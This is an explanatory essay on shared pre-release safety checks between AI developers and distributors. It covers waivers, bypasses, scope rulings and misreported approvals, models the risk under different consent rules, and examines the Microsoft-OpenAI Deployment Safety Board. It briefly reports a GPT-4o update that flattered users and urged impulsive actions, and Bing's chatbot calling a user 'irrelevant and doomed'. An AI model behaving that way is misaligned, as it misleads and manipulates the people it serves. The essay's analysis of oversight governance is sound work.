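# How partners in AI development can stop one of them from waiving agreed safety checks

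## What a shared safety check is and how one party can get around it

A shared safety check is a test, review or approval that two or more parties have agreed must come before a release or deployment. AI companies make such agreements because the company that trains a large model is often not the only one that offers it to the public. A second company may run the model on its own servers and sell it inside its own products. Outside specialists may test it, and a government may buy or review it. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes that date from 2021. Such agreements are vulnerable because one party usually controls the release and could go ahead without the others.

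### Who takes part

The developer trains the model, producing its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them and enough computing power can operate the model.

The distributor brings the model to customers, usually through a cloud service or inside products such as a search engine. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, covers three such arrangements (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic). At least two gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, sometimes with rights to test or commercialise it. In at least one, the two companies placed employees in each other's teams.

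Those findings rest on documents from 2024 and earlier, and the terms have since changed. In a summary of the October 2025 Microsoft-OpenAI deal, Lockwood noted that Microsoft's licence to "research IP" could end early, but that this category excluded model weights and Microsoft kept its rights to what was excluded. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

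An outside evaluator may also be a party to a shared check. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation other than its developer. Governments can take part as customers, by requiring a safety check in a purchase contract, or as reviewers. Microsoft, Google and xAI have backed government-led testing of their models, according to UC Today's *The New Standard*.

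The law may not reach all of these parties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act puts its duties on "frontier developers", which excludes companies that only host, license or deploy somebody else's model. Under that statute, at least, such a company's promise to wait for a safety check may rest only on its contract with the developer.

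### What counts as a release

Partners who agree that a model needs approval "before release" can still disagree about whether a release is happening. California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model to use, change, copy or build into other software. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A July 2026 federal bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) has nearly the same wording, including the exception.

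Few companies release a model to everyone at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several release strategies, including gradual release, gated access and hosted access. With hosted access, customers use the model through a controlled interface and never possess it. Partnership on AI (2024) points out in its guidance for developers that this lets the host restrict and monitor what customers do. Microsoft (2023) says it released Bing Chat, its search chatbot, as a limited preview and then expanded access in increments. Staged release raises the question of whether a shared check requires approval at every stage or only at the first.

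In a limited live test, which is smaller still, the company gives the new model to a small share of real users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one (an A/B test). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs this test only after it has run automated evaluations, had its own experts try the model and applied the safety tests that can block a launch.

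In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o went through that sequence. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the test users liked it, and OpenAI launched it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI later said launching was the wrong call and concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". No partner had a vote in that decision, but the episode is relevant to shared checks because OpenAI's own practice puts safety tests before even a small live trial, and because good trial results outweighed the experts' doubts.

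Internal deployment is the hardest case to classify. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper also reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public release, so a contract that uses the word without defining it does little to settle whether internal use counts. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. An internal system can also move gradually from experiment to daily use, with no single moment that staff would recognise as deployment.

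California's statute, in the text from Counsel Stack, requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York defined "extensively". In a partnership, the distributor's own employees might also start using their copy of the model without any public release. The usual definition of internal deployment does not fit this case because the distributor did not develop the model.

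### The terms, in one example

Suppose a developer and a distributor sign an agreement under which both must approve each new model before release. The developer finishes a model and sends the distributor a copy, because the distributor's engineers need it to prepare their servers. The distributor runs a search assistant with 40 million users in one country. It wants to try the new model on 1% of them, or 400,000 people, but the developer has not yet approved the release.

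The distributor here is the operator, the party that has practical control of the release and could go ahead alone. The developer is the partner, which is any other party to the check. The roles depend on the release, so if the developer wanted to offer the same model on its own website, it would be the operator and the distributor would be the partner.

A consent rule sets whether a release needs approval from one party, a majority or everyone. In the example it needs everyone's, and the choice of rule affects how often a dangerous model gets through. Stop authority is the power to halt a release or operation without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI (2025) has a version of it within a single company, since its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major model release until safety concerns are resolved. A party whose approval is necessary can refuse it before a launch, but if alarming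 reports come in once the trial is running, the developer would need stop authority, because a right to refuse approval can't stop a trial that has already begun.

Three more terms describe how a requirement can fall away:

- A waiver is an open decision that an agreed requirement will not apply in a stated case.
- A bypass is going ahead without the check and without a decision to waive it.
- A scope ruling is a decision on whether a particular model, feature or test falls under the check at all.

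The distributor's legal right to go ahead depends on contracts, while its practical ability depends on having a copy of the model, servers, engineers and users. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed that Microsoft had both in a 2023 interview that FTC staff quote. If OpenAI disappeared, he said, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, the computing power and the data. He was talking about business continuity rather than overruling a safety review, but the same rights and resources would serve for either.

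A distributor may have the right to launch a model without the ability to do so, or the reverse. If it has a valid licence but only hosted access, the developer can stop the launch by closing the connection. If it has a copy of the model but no permission, it can launch immediately, and the developer can take legal action only after finding out. The distributor in the example has the ability to launch, but its right is less clear. Its licence to serve the developer's models may be in one document and its duty to seek approval in another. Unless the licence is conditional on meeting that duty, the distributor could break its safety promise and keep its licence.

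### Five ways to defeat the check

The crudest way to get around a shared check is to skip it. The distributor's engineers switch the 400,000 users to the new model one night and tell nobody at the developer. This is called a bypass. It leaves the developer no decision to contest, and the developer learns of the trial from a server log, a user's complaint or a journalist. According to Madhyamam's account of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance.

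Alternatively, a vice-president at the distributor acknowledges in a memo that the agreement requires the developer's approval, but decides to go without it this once because the trial is small and a competitor is about to launch. The reasons might be good, and if both companies had signed the memo, it would be an ordinary waiver. The fault is that the distributor waived the check alone. The developer can at least object if it is sent the memo.

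A party can also decide that the check does not apply. The distributor's lawyers conclude that the agreement covers "release" and that a 1% trial is an evaluation. On this view, the distributor has waived nothing because no check was required. An exception like California's makes the argument somewhat more credible, but it is odd to call 400,000 people evaluators when they do not know they are testing anything.

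The lawyers could also argue that the model is an adjusted version of one the developer approved last spring, not a new model. Kwon and Casper describe the same loophole in regulation, where companies largely decide which changes are material. They imagine a system that its owner assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February. By March its capabilities may differ substantially, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure.

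Scope rulings, which decide whether a check applies, are harder to police than outright skipping because honest people can disagree about them and the operator usually has better information. An operator whose bypass is discovered can also claim that it never thought the check applied. A ruling dated before the launch is therefore much more credible than one that appears afterwards.

Partners can let a third party decide such questions. According to Lockwood's summary, the October 2025 deal between OpenAI and Microsoft required a panel to verify whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI of broadly human-level ability. Some of Microsoft's rights would end if the panel confirmed that it had. Willison (2026) reads the April 2026 terms as having ended the AGI clause, but the clause showed that two companies with a great deal of money at stake could agree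 to let someone else judge whether a disputed definition had been met.

A fourth way is to report an approval that was never given. The head of the search product tells the distributor's executives that the developer has signed off, when the developer has approved only an earlier version, or only laboratory tests. The executives would have stopped the trial had they known, so the false report keeps them, as well as the developer, from enforcing the check. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and a board member later learned that it had approved only one. A false report can do the same damage when it is a mistake, for example because a manager misread an email.

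Finally, the distributor can follow the agreed procedure but leave the developer no time to check the results. For example, it might send the test results on Friday evening for a trial that starts on Monday morning, when the developer's staff need two weeks to repeat the important tests. The staff must then either approve a model they have not examined or refuse and be blamed for the delay. If the agreement treats silence as consent, the model is approved once the deadline passes, even if they never answer.

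### The case against requiring everyone's approval

Delay is the first drawback of responding to these problems by strictly requiring joint approval of everything. If the developer's review takes ten working days and the distributor's takes fifteen, the model is delayed by fifteen working days if the reviews run at the same time and twenty-five if one must finish before the other begins.

The wait for approval also applies to repairs. When OpenAI realised that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, it changed the model's instructions late on a Sunday night and started a full rollback on the Monday. If every change to a live model had needed two companies' approval, OpenAI would have had to wait for the other company before making either change.

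Strict checks can also discourage caution. Partnership on AI advises developers to deploy frontier models in limited, experimental settings and study the effects before considering full deployment. If a trial on 1% of users needs the same approval as a worldwide launch, a distributor has less reason to run the trial first, and may not discover the model's faults until it has launched worldwide.

The second drawback of requiring both parties to agree is deadlock, because two parties cannot form a majority to break a tie. If the contract doesn't say what happens next, the model stays unreleased, and the party that prefers the status quo gets its way. Other clauses can make this worse. The FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. If such a contract also required joint approval,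 the distributor could block the developer's release as well as its own by refusing to approve. A rule that is too rigid may also lead to more bypasses than a looser one, because a blocked operator that already has a copy of the model is tempted to try one of the five ways around the check.

The last objection is that partners in AI are often rivals, so either one could use a safety check to hold back the other. One cloud company in the FTC study saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. If a distributor like that were three months from finishing its own model, it would profit from every week its partner's model spent under review. A developer could also benefit from delay. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, and a developer with other outlets could find safety reasons to hold up one distributor's version while customers went elsewhere.

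This argument rests on incentives, since the FTC's findings establish the rivalry but do not show that anyone has misused a safety review. Even the suspicion of misuse can do harm, because a sincere objection and a strategic one look the same to outsiders. A developer who says the tests did not cover the local language may be right and may also gain millions from the delay. The distributor then has a strong reason to call the objection a pretext.

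## How much protection is lost when one approval is enough

Whether joint approval is worth its delays depends partly on how many mistakes a second reviewer catches. The basic theory comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986). They compared two ways of organising people who sometimes make mistakes when accepting or rejecting projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two offices approve it, one after the other. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can take on a project, even if the other has already turned it down.

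Suppose each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability p. If both must approve, the project passes with probability p². If either approval is enough, it passes with probability p + (1 − p)p. The difference is 2p(1 − p), the chance that the reviewers disagree. It is positive for good and bad projects alike, so requiring only one approval lets more of both through.

### Two reviewers and a waiver

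Suppose the operator and the partner each have one reviewer. Each reviewer approves an unsafe model with probability 0.1 and rejects a safe one with probability 0.2. Their mistakes are independent, so an error by one does not change the chance of an error by the other. The probabilities are illustrative.

If both reviewers must approve, an unsafe model is released only when both wrongly approve it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A safe model is released only when both correctly approve it (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), so the rule blocks it with probability 0.36. If either approval is enough, an unsafe model is blocked only when both reviewers reject it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so it is released with probability 0.19. A safe model is blocked only when both wrongly reject it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

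Now suppose the operator can waive the partner's refusal and does so whenever its own reviewer approves. The partner's opinion then no longer changes any outcome, so the error rates are those of the operator's reviewer alone.

| Consent rule | Unsafe model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Operator can waive the partner's refusal | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Either approval is enough | 0.19 | 0.04 |

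The waiver makes an unsafe release ten times as likely. An operator might use it more sparingly. If it waives a share w of the partner's refusals, and is no better than chance at identifying the mistaken ones, the probability of releasing an unsafe model is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9w). At w = 0.1 this is 0.019, so overruling one refusal in ten nearly doubles unsafe releases.

The calculation also assumes that each reviewer assesses a model only once, as Sah and Stiglitz assumed for their projects. An operator could resubmit a refused model until it passes. If each review were independent of earlier ones, three attempts under joint approval would raise the chance of an unsafe release from 0.01 to about 0.03.

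The assumption that error rates are fixed is more doubtful, and Sah and Stiglitz dropped it in the second half of their paper. A reviewer who knows that someone else will check the same project can be more lenient. They showed that, when both reviewers use the same standard, the most profitable standard is lower in a hierarchy, where both must approve, than in a polyarchy, where either can. Joint approval may therefore block fewer safe models than the table shows. Suppose both reviewers relax, so that each wrongly approves an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and wrongly rejects a safe one with probability 0.1. If both must approve, they release an unsafe model with probability 0.04 and block a safe one with probability 0.19. Both probabilities are lower than for one strict reviewer working alone.

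But if the operator's reviewer has become lenient because the partner will also check, and the operator then waives the partner's refusal, the only remaining check is a review that passes one unsafe model in five. The operator would have been safer with a strict reviewer of its own and no partner.

### When several parties can each release

The risk of an unsafe release grows with the number of parties that can each approve it alone. Suppose five companies each hold a copy of an unsafe model, each reviews it separately, and any of them can release it. If each has a 0.9 chance of correctly holding back, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance of an unsafe release is about 0.41.

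Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each party estimates an action's value to everyone, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic party therefore decides for the whole group. If the action is in fact harmful by one standard deviation of the error, there is about an even chance that at least one of four parties will go ahead, even though every party wants the common good. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who in 1859 brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, which many other people could have done but had not.

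The same reasoning counts against giving every company a veto. If all five must approve, the rule blocks a safe model about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic party now decides. Their suggestions include sharing information, holding a majority vote, and having each party demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone, but they do not recommend unanimity as a general cure.

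Majority voting does very well under these assumptions. Requiring three approvals out of five would release an unsafe model with probability 0.009 and block a safe one with probability 0.058. If two partners added an outside reviewer and decided by majority, the probabilities would be 0.028 and 0.104, both lower than if either partner decided alone. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied how the best committee size and level of consensus change with circumstances, including the cost of each extra evaluation.

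Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same security clearance. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up the objection. It is weaker for a model release than for a leak like Ellsberg's, because a company that releases early usually expects to make money from it.

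### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

All these figures depend on independence, and partners who review the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. Their correlation, written ρ, measures how far their mistakes coincide. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together. If each wrongly approves an unsafe model with probability q, both do so with probability

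q² + ρq(1 − q).

The q² term is the risk if the reviewers were independent, and the rest is the extra risk from shared mistakes. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, more than five times the risk with independent reviewers. The risk would be the same if the reviewers were independent but the operator waived half of its partner's refusals. When either approval is enough, correlation slightly lowers the risk, from 0.19 to 0.145, because it is less common for only one reviewer to err.

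Shared test data is an obvious way to get a correlation this high. Suppose two reviewers both rely on the operator's test results to judge 1,900 unsafe models. The tests miss the danger in 100 of them, perhaps because every test question is in English and the fault appears only in Hindi, so both reviewers approve all 100. The results do show the danger in the other 1,800, but each reviewer independently misreads them 5% of the time, which adds 90 wrong approvals each. Each reviewer therefore wrongly approves 190 models, or 10%. Both wrongly approve the same 100, plus four or five others by coincidence. That overlap is 5.5% of the 1,900 models, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

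More reviewers with the same test results would not help with those 100 models. The partner would help more by writing its own tests. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes the general point that agreement is weaker evidence when evaluators share training data, prompts, evidence or scoring rules.

Some of the best measurements concern AI models that grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was between 0.33 and 0.39 across three datasets. Kohli divided the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ and found that the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. In one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, but fewer than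 one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine equally accurate independent judges.

Judging sentences is very different from reviewing a model for dangerous capabilities, so Kohli's correlations are only a rough guide. Using them in the formula above would raise the chance that two reviewers both pass an unsafe model from 0.01 to between 0.04 and 0.045.

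Choosing AI judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same provider have more correlated errors, but that more accurate models tend to err together even when their providers differ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Two partners who both hand their reviews to leading AI models may therefore get much less protection than two independent reviews would give.

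### When a second approval is worth its cost

Joint approval prevents some unsafe releases but also blocks some safe ones, so whether to require it depends on how harmful each mistake is. In the earlier example of independent reviewers, if 5% of models are unsafe, then out of 1,000 models, 50 are unsafe and 950 are safe.

- If either approval is enough, 0.19 × 50 = 9.5 unsafe models get out and the rule blocks 0.04 × 950 = 38 safe ones.
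- If both must approve, 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 unsafe models get out and the rule blocks 0.36 × 950 = 342 safe ones.

Requiring both approvals therefore prevents 9 unsafe releases but blocks 304 additional safe models. It is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than about 34 times (304 ÷ 9) as much harm as blocking a safe model.

Sah and Stiglitz offer a more intuitive way to reach this number. The two rules give different results only when one reviewer approves the model and the other rejects it. The reviewers disagree about an unsafe model with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and about a safe one with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Safe models are also much more common, so the odds that a model they disagree about is safe are about 34 to 1.

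This helps explain why waivers can seem reasonable. An operator that overruled its partner every time they disagreed would be right in about 34 cases out of 35. After a dozen harmless cases, its managers could easily conclude that the partner is overcautious. They would be wrong if the harm in the thirty-fifth case outweighed the benefit from the other 34.

The rule that lets the operator waive a refusal is exactly halfway between the other two, with 5 unsafe releases and 190 blocked safe models. Joint approval is better than the waiver rule if an unsafe release is more than 34 times as bad as a blocked safe model, and accepting either approval is better if it is less than 34 times as bad. The waiver rule is therefore never the best of the three, at least when both reviewers are equally good.

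The threshold of 34 depends heavily on the share of models that are unsafe. It would fall to about 7 if 20% were unsafe and rise to 176 if only 1% were. Shared test data can also raise it by making the partners' wrong approvals correlated. If that correlation (ρ) is 0.5 and wrong rejections stay independent, joint approval prevents only 4.5 unsafe releases per 1,000 models, and the threshold doubles to about 68.

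The harm from blocking a product also varies, since a refusal that ends the product does far more harm than one that delays it by two weeks while the partner runs another test. If most refusals only cause a delay, an unsafe release could plausibly do 34 times as much harm. A chatbot that gives useful help with a biological weapon would easily pass that threshold, though one that only gives dull answers would not.

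### Who pays for a mistake

Partners can agree on every probability above and still prefer different rules. Suppose an unsafe release does $60 million of harm and blocking a safe model costs $1 million in lost sales. The ratio of harm to lost sales is 60, so joint approval is the cheaper rule for the two companies together. But the operator bears all of the lost sales and only half of the harm, so its own ratio is 30, and it does better if one approval is enough.

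The partner's incentives are skewed the other way because it bears the other $30 million and loses no sales. It would favour joint approval even if an unsafe release did very little harm, and it may refuse approval too readily.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes this conflict in an economic model of AI release that compares two racing developers with a planner who looks after both. The planner counts the damage from a catastrophe twice, because both developers suffer it, while each developer considers only its own position. Fear of a catastrophe can make matters worse in this model, because a developer that believes it is safer than its rival has more reason to move first as the expected damage grows. An operator could sincerely make the same argument for a waiver if a less careful competitor were about to launch.

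A yes-or-no decision can also make the conflict look sharper than it is. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory whose new system could help both attackers and defenders of computer networks. The laboratory decides how long to give defenders early access by weighing their welfare against what it loses by delaying the public release. In the simulations, early access for defenders did better than either immediate release or withholding the system. The model has only one laboratory and no partners, so it cannot show how a waiver would affect the outcome. But it suggests that partners should look for limited forms of release before they argue over a full one, since the operator loses less from a refusal if it can still serve some customers.

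Waivers may also change how carefully the partner reviews. Suppose the partner's reviewer can spend two weeks repeating the operator's tests, but knows that the operator waives four refusals out of five. Even if she finds a serious fault, her refusal will stop the release only one time in five. That gives her employer less reason to fund the two weeks of work and gives her less reason to do it well. This is an argument from incentives, not an experimental result. Sah and Stiglitz mention that people may put in less effort when they receive orders than when they take part in a decision, but they left this out of their model. Some reviewers will work hard regardless, out of professional pride or to be on record as having been right.

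If effort does fall, unsafe models are also more likely to get through when the operator doesn't use its waiver. Suppose the partner's reviewer starts to skim and her chance of passing an unsafe model rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Then the probability that both reviewers approve an unsafe model rises from 0.01 to 0.03, and in those cases the model passes without a waiver.

### Searching for a release that everyone accepts

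When partners disagree, there may be some version of the release they would all approve. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study how to find it. They assume a fixed set of options and allow mixtures, such as sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a safer one. Each stakeholder scores every option and accepts a mixture if its average score reaches a personal minimum. The algorithm has no access to the scores or the minimums. It proposes a mixture, each stakeholder answers yes or no, and it uses the answers to choose the next proposal.

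Choo and colleagues prove that their algorithm either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or correctly reports that none exists. In one of their examples, each option on its own is unacceptable to at least one of three stakeholders, but all three accept a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%. In another, one stakeholder wants at least 60% of the first option and the other wants at least 60% of the second, so no mixture can satisfy both. Deadlocked partners who knew this could stop haggling over the existing options and change the model or add safeguards. They also show that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, but this hardly matters with two or three partners.

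Choo and colleagues' proof assumes that the stakeholders' answers are honest and reliable; they set aside strategic behaviour and leave unreliable judgments to future work. A partner that wanted to stall could reject every proposal, and the algorithm would report that no acceptable release exists. Unanimous acceptance also does not make a release safe, because two partners who rely on the same faulty tests can both accept a dangerous model, with or without the algorithm.

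Averaging also works poorly against some dangers. Suppose the partners agree to send only 10% of requests, chosen at random, to the riskier model. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can keep asking, and twenty attempts give him an 88% chance of reaching that model at least once.

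## The Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

The joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) of Microsoft and OpenAI is the best-documented shared safety check in AI. Its job was to review powerful models before either company released them. At least three problems arose with this process in 2022 and 2023: the unapproved test in India, the misreported approval of GPT-4 features, and a later model that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allegedly told a colleague did not need to go before the DSB.

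OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the safety board, oversaw Altman and could fire him, as it briefly did in November 2023. But the directors relied largely on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided.

### What the two companies agreed

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit, each company published a short description of the safety board. Microsoft wrote that its processes dated from 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft offered those models to cloud customers and built them into its own products, so both companies had releases to review.

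The companies first defined capability thresholds together. A model above a threshold had to go to the safety board before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in another product such as Bing. Staff prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The documents covered adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and in some cases assessments by outsiders. The review also included "capability discovery", a search for things the model could do.

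Microsoft then ran another review on its own, testing the model inside the finished product, where it could add protections that the model alone lacked. In Bing Chat, these included filters that could block harmful answers and a limit on exchanges per session, because long conversations tended to drift. Microsoft also said that it updated its measurements each time the product changed. This review could catch faults that the safety board had missed, but it gave OpenAI no further say.

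OpenAI described a more powerful body than Microsoft did. Microsoft wrote that the safety board reviewed models, while OpenAI wrote that it "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". A company that needs approval has to wait for it, but a review can end in advice that the company is free to ignore. OpenAI added that the safety board had no role in decisions before deployment, such as whether to train a model of a certain size. By the time a model reached the board, the companies had already paid to train it and had a strong reason to want it released.

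Neither description names the board's members or states how many of them had to approve a release. A unanimity rule would have let either company block the other's releases, while under majority rule a company with more seats could have outvoted its partner. The descriptions also do not explain who decided whether a model was above a threshold, whether anyone could waive a review, what would happen to a company that ignored the board, or whether a trial on a small share of users counted as a deployment.

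Both companies wrote these descriptions after the Indian test, and Microsoft noted that it was still refining the process, so the rules in 2022 may have differed. The reviewers from both companies also seem to have worked from the same set of documents, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes.

### The test in India

Microsoft tested chatbots on Bing users in India long before it launched one worldwide. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023 that these tests had begun in late 2020 and had used earlier models. But in 2022 it gave some users in India an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises *The New Yorker*'s finding that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance.

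Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Accounts differ on when it did so. Madhyamam puts the confirmation after *The New Yorker* published its investigation in April 2026, but that date is doubtful.

The choice of model mattered because OpenAI has said that GPT-4 was the first deployment eligible for the safety board's review. If the Indian users had been talking to an older model, Microsoft would not have needed approval, and Shaw's denial would have been a complete defence. Microsoft removed that defence when it confirmed that it had used GPT-4. As Madhyamam describes it, the confirmation concerns which model Microsoft used. The claim that Microsoft lacked approval comes from *The New Yorker* and from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, both of which drew on insiders.

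It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI advised against it, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both can be true if some OpenAI staff knew about Microsoft's plan and the directors did not.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, found out by chance when an employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours, including at that meeting, without mentioning it, according to *The New Yorker*'s account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said that people had "kind of completely ignored" the incident. Hagey's book also reports that Altman failed to tell the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

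The employee's use of the word "breach" suggests that at least one person inside OpenAI already believed Microsoft had broken a rule rather than merely found a gap in one.

None of these accounts describes a decision to waive the check, so according to them the test bypassed it. Microsoft could have argued that a small test was not a deployment, which would have shifted the dispute to the scope of the check. Shaw instead denied that the model was GPT-4. If Microsoft did have a scope ruling from 2022, it would have been a better defence than a denial the company later had to withdraw.

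### Whether a low-risk bypass matters

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified about the test in India in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she considered the model low-risk but thought the precedent mattered.

One can reasonably argue that it did not matter much, because GPT-4 was far less capable than today's models and a limited test exposes fewer people than a worldwide launch. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer and co-chair of its internal council on responsible AI, made a related argument after Bing's chatbot unsettled Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, in February 2023. He said such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). If he was right, a company can find these faults only by letting the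 public use the chatbot.

Users in India had apparently discovered the behaviour already, which weakens Scott's argument. Fortune describes a user named Gupta who had a hostile exchange with an earlier version of the chatbot months before Roose did. The chatbot called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed", claimed that nobody would believe a complaint, and dismissed Gupta's suggestion of sharing screenshots as futile. Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4, since Microsoft had also tested older models in India. But the exchange shows that live testing could reveal the problem and that Microsoft could still launch a chatbot that had it.

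A live test is useful only if the results reach someone who can delay the launch. Microsoft did not tell the safety board about the test, so the board could not ask for complaints from Indian users or give the results a second review.

Campbell's point about precedent is stronger because GPT-4 was the first model the agreement covered. Microsoft ignored the safety board at the first opportunity, when it had relatively little to lose by doing so and nobody had yet established the consequences. A partner that lets such a case pass may find it harder to object to the next one, especially if the first did no visible damage.

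The test may also have affected more than the people who took part. Bing's chatbot became known as Sydney, and thezvi argues that its behaviour had permanent consequences because the idea of Sydney entered the text that companies use to train later models. He does not measure this effect, but if he is right, the number of users in a test is a poor guide to how far its consequences can spread.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a wider public in February 2023. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, Microsoft disclosed that preview users had been talking to an early version of it for up to five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Lokmat Times, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly, warning that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. It also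 reports that Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing.

Microsoft was free to reject these warnings because they were only advice, but it should not have been free to reject a refusal by the safety board. Microsoft says the board did review GPT-4, but its statement doesn't give the date or the result. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's representatives approved the launch their company had warned about, or whether anyone asked them beforehand.

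### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman claimed that three GPT-4 features had been approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* quotes a description of them as "somewhat controversial". Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and discovered the error.

Unlike in the Indian case, the safety board had apparently considered the features and withheld its consent from two of them. The result was then misreported to the directors. Even if OpenAI never released those two features, the directors had lost the chance to ask why the safety board had held them back.

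Hagey's account does not show that Altman meant to mislead anyone, and he may have misunderstood the result. But Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", according to Fortune (2024). She was speaking from direct experience, though not under oath, and she had an interest in defending the decision to fire Altman because she was one of the directors who made it.

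A later dispute shows how a statement can mislead without being strictly false. In early 2024, after *The Wall Street Journal* described Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, he insisted at an internal meeting that he had "looped in" OpenAI's safety teams. Jan Leike, who led one of those teams, wrote urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan, as thezvi recounts from *The New Yorker*. An email is enough to loop a team in, but employees who hear the phrase from their chief executive may think the team has no objection.

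Directors can guard against this by reading the safety board's decisions themselves. A written decision listing one approved feature would have exposed the error as soon as Altman mentioned three. But the board's decisions would not have revealed the test in India, because there was no review and so no decision to read. To find a bypass, the directors would also have needed a list of every model that either company had put in front of users, so they could check for any without a matching approval.

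### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing legal ruling

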